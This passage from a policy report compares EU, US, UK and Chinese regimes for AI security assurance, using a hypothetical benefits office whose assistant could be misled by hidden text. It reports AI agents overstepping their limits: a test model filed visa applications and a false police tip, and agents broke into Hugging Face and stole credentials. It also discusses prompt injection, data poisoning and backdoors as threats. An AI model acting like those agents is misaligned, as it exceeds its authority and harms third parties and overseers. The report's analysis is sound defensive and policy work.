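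Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, including those in Article 15. The lack of standards could therefore force some manufacturers to pay for an outside assessment they would otherwise not need.

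Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A system that keeps learning in use does not need one for changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment.

### Harmonised standards and the missing cybersecurity standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one has a legal advantage. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to find a reason to doubt that the system complies. A maker that uses its own methods has to explain why they are good enough. International management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't give this presumption, and neither does the baseline AI security standard from ETSI, another European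 standards body.

The AI Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning the way a company organises design, testing, documentation and changes. CEN-CENELEC, the two standards bodies that produced it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, rather than Article 15. If the benefits office followed it, authorities would presume that the office managed its work properly, but not that its assistant could withstand hidden text.

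The standard meant to fill that gap, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Public comments on it closed in Germany on 15 July 2026. According to its abstract, it will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical measures, but its list of attacks closely follows the one in Article 15. DIN, the German standards body, says it covers security problems specific to AI, not conventional cybersecurity, so the office would need other standards for its upload portal.

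The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. In October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

The standards bodies responded by shortening their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final formal vote if it passes the earlier round of comments and voting. They call this exceptional and temporary, and point out that all national members can still take part in the earlier round. But when they skip the vote, they leave the comments for the standard's next version, so a security engineer who spots a weak test in the draft might still see it published.

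Speed also makes it more important for outsiders to see who is writing the rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for greater openness. Companies have a strong interest in what counts as adequate testing, which a harmonised standard can largely decide.

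### What applies in December 2026

Makers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them a few days earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's stated reasons are late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What applies from then |
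|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that release general-purpose models, and rules for notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
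| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the eight areas, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned |

The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply in December 2027 even if the cybersecurity standard is late again. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support ready in time, but two deadlines have already passed.

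The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 15, but it made many smaller changes elsewhere. It moved machinery out of the Act's main procedure, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. To ease the shortage of assessors, it lets many notified bodies approved under product laws also assess AI, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

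The company that supplies the office's language model already has some duties. Companies that release general-purpose models must tell businesses that build on those models what the models can and can't do. For the most capable models, they must also carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against attack. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these models and instead recommends a code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

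### The Cyber Resilience Act

A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives examples of covered products, from smart door locks and routers to operating systems and password managers. The law also covers cloud services that a product needs in order to work. The first standard supporting the law, published on 18 November 2026, sets out general principles, and more than 30 others are in preparation.

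Most of the law's duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report some security problems since 11 September 2026. If they learn that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale.

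Only real attacks trigger the reporting duty, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers found before anyone was known to have used it against a customer, would not have to be reported. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but authorities will learn little from near misses.

A more difficult rule for AI products will apply from December 2027, when manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Programmers can usually patch a flaw in a router, but if David C is right, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A strict reading of the rule could therefore keep many AI assistants off the market. Authorities are more likely to accept designs that limit what a model can do after a successful prompt injection, because the law ties the rule to an assessment of the product's risks. Nobody has tested this in court yet.

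The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act both apply to a connected product that is also a high-risk AI system. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, it can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. Encrypted connections and timely updates wouldn't be enough if the manufacturer ignored poisoned training data. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

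The benefits office's assistant probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the office built it for its own use and doesn't sell it. If a company sold the office a similar assistant to install on the office's computers, the company would have to comply. The operating systems and browsers the office buys are covered in any case.

### The benefits office assesses its assistant

The assistant is almost certainly high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In *Essential Services*, the European Commission gives the example of a high-risk system that only recommends a decision on unemployment benefit to a caseworker, so adding a caseworker's approval would not move the office's assistant into a lower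 class.

The office could avoid the high-risk requirements by giving the assistant less to do. The Commission treats a tool that summarises medical reports as exempt if the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The office would still have to record why the exemption applied and register the tool. The exemption also assumes that the caseworker reads the original reports, which matters because hidden text in a report could distort its summary.

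For the full assistant, the office is both the maker, which the Act calls the provider, and the user, which it calls the deployer. Much of the assurance case could go into its file:

| Requirement | Evidence the office could use |
|---|---|
| Risk management | An analysis of hazards such as hidden text, forged agreements and wrong appeal deadlines |
| Technical documentation | A description of the CaMeL design, its policies and the rented model |
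| Automatic records | Logs of documents read, tools called and letters approved |
| Human oversight | The hold on repayment demands, and the trial with 20 planted mistakes |
| Accuracy | Results from 3,000 past claims, with the error rate declared in the instructions |
| Cybersecurity | Attempts by informed testers to get hidden text past the checks |
| Quality management | Procedures for suppliers, complaints and model updates, perhaps following EN 18286 |
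| Monitoring in use | Regular planted mistakes, and new tests after each update |

The Act doesn't require an assurance case, so the office could file all these documents without ever explaining why they support its conclusion.

Under the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI, the office checks that its quality management meets Article 17 and that its documentation shows compliance with the technical requirements. It also checks that it designed the assistant, and monitors it, as the documentation describes. It then signs the declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the assistant in an EU database. As a public body using the assistant, it must also assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights.

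The office needs its model supplier's help to do all of this, because only the supplier knows how it trained the model. The Act requires a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will provide, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement could require the supplier to give notice before each update, so that the office has time to repeat its tests, but it probably couldn't secure proof that the model has no backdoor.

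No outsider has to examine the file before the first letter goes out. A national authority may examine it later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority. If the office bought a finished assistant from the company that made the model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that company, and the national authority would still supervise the benefits office. These checks give the office a reason to be honest, but each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

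The office gets extra time, until 2 August 2030, to meet the high-risk requirements if it puts the assistant into service before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a supplier's new model counts as such a change. A full security redesign probably would, which gives an office running an older, unprotected assistant a reason not to rebuild it to resist the landlord's hidden text.

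## How do the United States and the United Kingdom use voluntary standards and government testing?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law like the EU's AI Act. A benefits office in either country could start using its assistant without signing a declaration of conformity. It would rely mainly on official advice, contracts with its suppliers and older laws, such as privacy law. Both governments also test the most capable AI models, usually before release and with the developer's agreement.

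### The joint guidelines of 2023

In 2023 the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, Britain's NCSC and America's CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* as a shared starting point. Another 21 agencies put their names to the guidelines, and 18 countries took part in all. The guidelines are mainly for organisations that build products on a model they host or rent, as the benefits office does.

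| Stage | What the guidelines recommend | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out who might attack and how, and restrict the actions the AI can trigger | Consider a dishonest landlord before deciding which tools the assistant needs |
| Development | Check suppliers, and document data, models and prompts | Ask how the provider protects its model, and record every change to the assistant's instructions |
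| Deployment | Protect the system, prepare for incidents and release it responsibly | Decide who can switch the assistant off and how letters will then go out |
| Operation and maintenance | Keep logs, monitor the system, manage updates and share information | Watch for unusual database queries, and repeat the tests after an update |

The guidelines recommend treating other people's models as untrusted code, and scanning and isolating them before use. These precautions might have protected some of the people who downloaded the fake OpenAI model from Hugging Face in 2026.

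The guidelines also place much of the responsibility on the suppliers of AI components, because customers often can't see or judge the risks. A supplier that can't remove a risk should tell its customers and advise them on using the component securely. The guidelines already named prompt injection as a threat, so a model provider that followed them would warn the benefits office about hidden text. But the office has no right to that warning, and nobody checks whether the provider follows the guidelines.

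### NIST's frameworks and one control in practice

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions. An organisation governs by deciding who is responsible, maps by working out where the system will operate and whom it could harm, measures by testing the system, and manages by acting on the results. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. For example, two benefits offices could follow the framework carefully and both find that hidden text deceives the same assistant in 2% of tests, but one might use the assistant and the other might not.

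NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. An office could use it to identify where its existing security programme needs to change. For example, the office's inventory of equipment and software would have to include models and prompts.

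NIST has a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, backups and logs. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to adapt them. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together.

Under NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, an organisation should give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. This is easy to apply to a caseworker who handles only housing claims. An AI assistant might process any of the office's claims over a year, so an organisation could wrongly conclude that it needs permanent access to every file. An overlay for agents could prevent this by treating each claim as a separate task.

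The office would then turn the text into settings. When a caseworker opens a claim, ordinary software could give the assistant a database session that covers only that applicant's file and expires when the work is done. NIST's assessment guide describes three ways to check a control: examining records, interviewing staff and testing. To test this control, an assessor would make the assistant request another tenant's file. The database should reject the request, even if hidden text has completely deceived the model. If the model declined to make the request, the test would not show whether the control works.

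NIST's security controls are usually voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must apply them to their own systems. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office also requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. AI used in decisions about government benefits normally counts as high-impact. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

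### Pre-release testing under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 covers the most capable models, not the products that other organisations build on them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the first time the administration has directly addressed evaluating such models before release.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the developer and the government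 choose those partners together. The public may wait longer than 30 days for the model, because the first release is only to these partners.

Industry objections seem to have shortened the review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders.

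Lawfare also points out that the order gives the review to the security agencies, although a civilian standards office had run the government's evaluations until then. The NSA has expertise in hacking and good reason to keep secret any test that would show attackers what a model can do, but outsiders can't check a classified benchmark. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The benefits office might learn only that its provider had released the model. Even the full results wouldn't show whether a landlord's hidden text could deceive the model, because the test measures hacking ability.

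### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a June 12 letter in which the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The department can send such an "is informed" letter to a single company in confidence. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Access returned on July 1.

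The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Sharing a model's weights would probably count as a release. But someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its outputs, and the department stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

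The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of a model's answers, a process called distillation, so access to the model gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's original instructions from object code, yet the rules don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A company challenged the letter in court on June 23.

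### Does this amount to licensing?

The June order says it does not create any mandatory licence or preclearance. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration has created one in practice. On June 26, OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it.

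Critics on the right reached a conclusion similar to that of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts Trump. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary approval system in disguise and treats the June restrictions as confirmation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model is allowed to output.

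Two companies' experience in one month is a small sample. Just Security notes that companies often accept voluntary regulation for self-interested reasons, so OpenAI's cooperation doesn't prove that the government forced it. An early buyer might also find a government-tested model more attractive. Still, a government request would have been hard to refuse. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch, and it changed that plan two weeks after the government had removed a competitor's models from the market.

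"Licensing" may be too generous a word, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, an application procedure and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the government acted arbitrarily and only after release, though it agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees the government's benchmark as a foundation for mandatory review. Several of these critics therefore object more to the secrecy and discretion than to government control itself.

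Secrecy is also a practical problem for assurance. A developer can't build a convincing case that its model meets a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held a competitor's model to the same standard.

### An accord and compulsory incident reports

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits would be internal and external, and the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the accord as "police yourselves".

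Within two weeks, the government was describing one duty, incident reporting, as compulsory. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

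The visa case also shows that a duty to report helps only after a company notices an incident. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, more than three months after the first application and weeks after the last. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay, but a requirement to monitor models during tests might have.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation,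 considers voluntary reports insufficient and calls for mandatory ones, backed by a power to investigate serious incidents. Without that power, officials would have to rely on the company's own account.

### State laws and the suit against OpenAI

Some states have passed laws with penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because each company writes its own framework, the state can more easily penalize a company for violating its framework than for writing a weak one.

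The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole data and credentials but injured nobody, so OpenAI might have been able to argue that this law didn't require it to report the break-in.

Texas gives a voluntary framework some legal force. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, bans certain deliberate misuses of AI. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The law therefore encourages companies to look for problems but doesn't require them to.

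On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is a test of liability after the fact, in which a court decides whether a company took enough care, even if no regulator had told it what to do.

Foreseeability will probably be difficult to decide. OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier, and the company hadn't applied its usual monitoring to the tests. But a strange message board is very different from an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. The court may also consider what careful developers normally do, and voluntary guidance can be evidence of that. The 2023 guidelines, to which OpenAI contributed, recommend monitoring and restrictions on what an AI component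 can do.

A lawsuit can reveal internal documents that a company would never publish, and the prospect of damages or penalties gives other developers a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, may take years, and decides only what was reasonable in one incident. It would also do little for a benefits applicant who lost a home because of an incorrect letter and couldn't afford a lawyer.

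### Britain's code and the ETSI standard

Britain has tried to turn its advice into an international standard. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice with 13 principles. ETSI, which writes standards for telecommunications and computing, based its technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on the code. In January 2026 ETSI announced a successor, EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles and has the higher status of a European standard.

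The specification covers the four stages of the 2023 guidelines and adds a fifth, the end of a system's life:

| Phase | Principles | One provision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: train staff, design for security, assess threats, keep people responsible | Give the AI only the permissions it needs on other systems (required) |
| Development | 5–9: protect assets, infrastructure and suppliers, keep documents, run tests | Use independent security testers (recommended) |
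| Deployment | 10: inform users and others affected | Explain the system's limitations and how it might fail (required) |
| Maintenance | 11–12: provide updates, monitor behaviour | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again (recommended) |
| End of life | 13: dispose of data and models | Securely delete the relevant data and settings (required) |

ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An organisation that claims to follow the specification must meet the requirements that apply to it but can skip the recommendations. It could therefore follow the specification without using an independent tester.

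The benefits office would count as both a developer and a system operator, because it built the assistant and runs it. It would have to test the assistant before using it, prepare a plan for incidents, give outsiders a way to report flaws and warn caseworkers before changing the model. If the model's provider knows of a threat that it can't resolve, the provider must tell the office, and the office must tell its caseworkers. The specification requires these warnings, which the 2023 guidelines only recommend.

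The specification also deals sensibly with poisoned training data. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover such data after training, if at all, so they must document how they obtained public data and ideally record the web address and date for each source. If someone later reported a poisoned website, the developer could use these records to check whether it had trained its model on data from that site. The records wouldn't, however, have stopped the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments from working.

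ETSI requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but, like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. According to the specification, AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. To compare two products, a buyer would have to ask each seller which attacks it tried and what the results were.

### What the AI Security Institute can and can't do

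Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. It has examined, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get past a developer's safeguards. In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that on some models this took its experts far longer than before. The time taken is useful evidence of how much effort an attacker would need, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

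*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. But the institute concentrates on models, and even a very good model test wouldn't cover the benefits office's database permissions or show whether its caseworkers read the letters they approve.

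The UK AI Security Institute also can't compel a developer to provide a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

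The White House reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between press reports of the request and of the reversal, but the institute may have gone without some models for longer.

Seventeen days can matter when companies release new models every few weeks. In this episode a foreign government intervened, apparently for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests, whereas the usual worry about voluntary testing is that a company will refuse because it expects a bad result. A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company whose government had told it not to comply. The company could also delay its British release.

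### A market for outside assessors

The British government also wants private companies to check AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors of other organisations' systems make up a fairly small part of this market. The department thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to using AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year from 2024.

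Buyers need a way to tell good assessors from bad ones. The roadmap proposed work on a code of ethics, a skills framework and the information that assessors need from their clients, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for assessors of critical systems, and that the national accreditation service, UKAS, certify the companies that meet them. This would go beyond the institute's current role, and they accept that it shouldn't overstretch the institute's technical staff.

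*BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched assurance schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. The biometrics work stems largely from the EU's AI Act, which sometimes requires an outside assessor. BSI is accredited to assess facial recognition and similar systems under that law. In Britain, the benefits office could hire BSI to test its language model's performance, but no general AI law would require it to.

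An outside assessor has less reason than the builder to overlook a fault. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring different expertise and may find different risks. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Outside assessors aren't fully independent either, because the client usually chooses and pays them and decides whether to publish the report.

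### The case for and against voluntary rules

The arrangements differ in what happens when a developer refuses to take part or a test goes badly:

| Arrangement | Who can refuse? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines, British code and ETSI standard | Anyone, unless a contract requires them | The organisation and whoever it tells | Nothing automatic |
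| NIST security controls | Private companies, but not federal agencies | The agency and its assessors | The agency must fix the weakness or formally accept the risk |
| US pre-release testing | Developers in law, though refusal may be costly | The government, and others it chooses | Perhaps a limited release, under unpublished rules |
| US incident reports | Nobody, according to the task force | The task force, those affected and the public | A demand for repairs, with no stated penalty |
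| California's transparency law | No large developer | The state sees incident reports, and the public sees the framework | Fines for breaking the law or the company's own framework |
| AI Security Institute tests | Developers, sometimes under pressure from Washington | The institute and the developer, and the public if they publish | The developer decides what to change |
| Private assessment | The client | The client and whoever it tells | The client decides, unless a law or contract settles it |

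Speed is an advantage of voluntary rules. ETSI published its specification about three months after the British code, while the EU's standards bodies are still working on a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, more than three years after the Commission requested standards. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a standard with legal effects needs more careful wording and wider agreement than a voluntary baseline.

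Voluntary rules also make it easier to use developers' expertise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the 2023 guidelines, and companies may show government testers more if they don't expect a fine for every fault. Testers can also change their methods as soon as attackers do, without waiting for a legislature. But this approach also lets companies influence the rules for their own products.

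The gaps are largest for developers that get little outside scrutiny. A famous developer has a reputation to protect and hears from officials when something goes wrong, but a small company that sells a benefits assistant may face neither pressure. The American order and the British institute both concentrate on the most capable models, while the benefits office's most dangerous mistake might be an ordinary one, such as giving the assistant access to every file. ETSI's specification addresses that mistake directly, but neither country has a general law requiring every office to follow it.

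Relying on goodwill is a problem for governments too. Britain's institute lost access to models because of a decision in Washington, and American developers had to adapt to a framework they couldn't show their customers. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, from Axios, describes case-by-case interventions that create major uncertainty for companies. Published compulsory rules could burden companies less than a voluntary system whose real conditions change from one model to the next.

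The benefits office can also make a voluntary standard binding by putting it in a contract. It could buy an assistant only from a supplier that agrees to follow ETSI's specification, treat the recommendation on independent testing as a requirement, and hand over the full results. It could also reserve the right to stop paying if a tester gets another tenant's details into a letter. A large department could probably get these terms from the company selling the assistant, but a small local office would have much less influence over the company that makes the underlying model.

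## How does China combine state review, standards and engineering?

In China, a voluntary standard can gain force even without a contract, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, uses one when it reviews generative AI services for public release. Other laws apply to anyone who runs a network, and a national governance framework offers non-binding advice.

### From binding law to advice

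| Layer | Status in December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Binding; the amended text took effect on 1 January 2026 | Protect networks, fix flaws and report incidents |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Assess and file public services that could influence opinion |
| Labelling rules | Binding since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
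| Interim measures on human-like services | Binding since 15 July 2026 | Keep AI companions from encouraging dependence |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard since 1 November 2025, used in filing | Pass numerical tests of training data and answers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Advice, published on 14 September 2026 | Classify risks and match safeguards to them |

The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) requires network operators to guard against intrusion, back up important data and keep relevant logs for at least six months. The protection a system needs depends on which of five levels it falls into, and the levels are based on the harm a successful attack could do. The benefits office would probably be at the second level or above, because a leak of doctors' letters could severely harm the people they describe. A provider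 that finds a flaw in its product must act immediately, tell users and report the flaw to the authorities.

In October 2025, lawmakers added an article about AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and stronger security supervision, but imposes no specific new duties on developers. The same amendment also raised fines, which may matter more. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for an ordinary operator that fails to protect its network rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million.

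China's AI-specific rules deal mostly with what the public sees. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the labelling rules, which require generated content to carry a visible or embedded identifier. An applicant could learn from a label on a benefits letter that a model wrote it, but not whether the sum was right. The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and work assistants (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026), so they wouldn't apply to the benefits office.

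### Filing and registration

The 2023 measures cover generative AI that a provider offers to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An application that simply calls a model someone else has filed needs only local registration. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October. In September and October, the national office completed 133 filings and local offices completed 224 registrations. Applications must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number.

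A Chinese benefits office that used AI only for internal work would fall outside the measures. If its assistant ran on a filed model and also answered applicants' questions on a public website, the office might have to register the assistant. The provider would already have tested the model, but before the office connected it to the case database and the letter-sending function, through which the landlord's hidden text causes harm.

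### What a provider does before launch

A company preparing to open a new chatbot to the public would follow GB/T 45654-2025, available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The "T" marks a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, this one supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that needs a filing number has a strong reason to follow it.

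Before collecting training data, the company takes a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website or an open dataset, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After collecting the data, it takes another sample and then filters all of the material. The company also needs licences, contracts or collection records for the data, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

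Data labelers must pass an assessment before they start, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. During training, the company treats the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It audits its software frameworks for vulnerabilities, inspects the model for backdoors, and separates the training environment from the one that serves the public.

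The company then prepares its tests. It needs at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 questions for judging the model's answers, 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates the keywords every week and the questions every month.

Before opening the service, the company also sets up checks on what users type, a complaints channel, monitoring staff and backups. Users must have an easy way to keep their text out of future training, for example within four clicks of the main screen. The company applies through its local cyberspace office and can display its filing number once the CAC has completed the filing. It must repeat its safety assessment after every important model update.

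### The numerical tests

In this table, "listed content" means the kinds of content that the standard tells providers to keep out.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% listed content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of listed content |
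| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% free of listed content |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of listed content |
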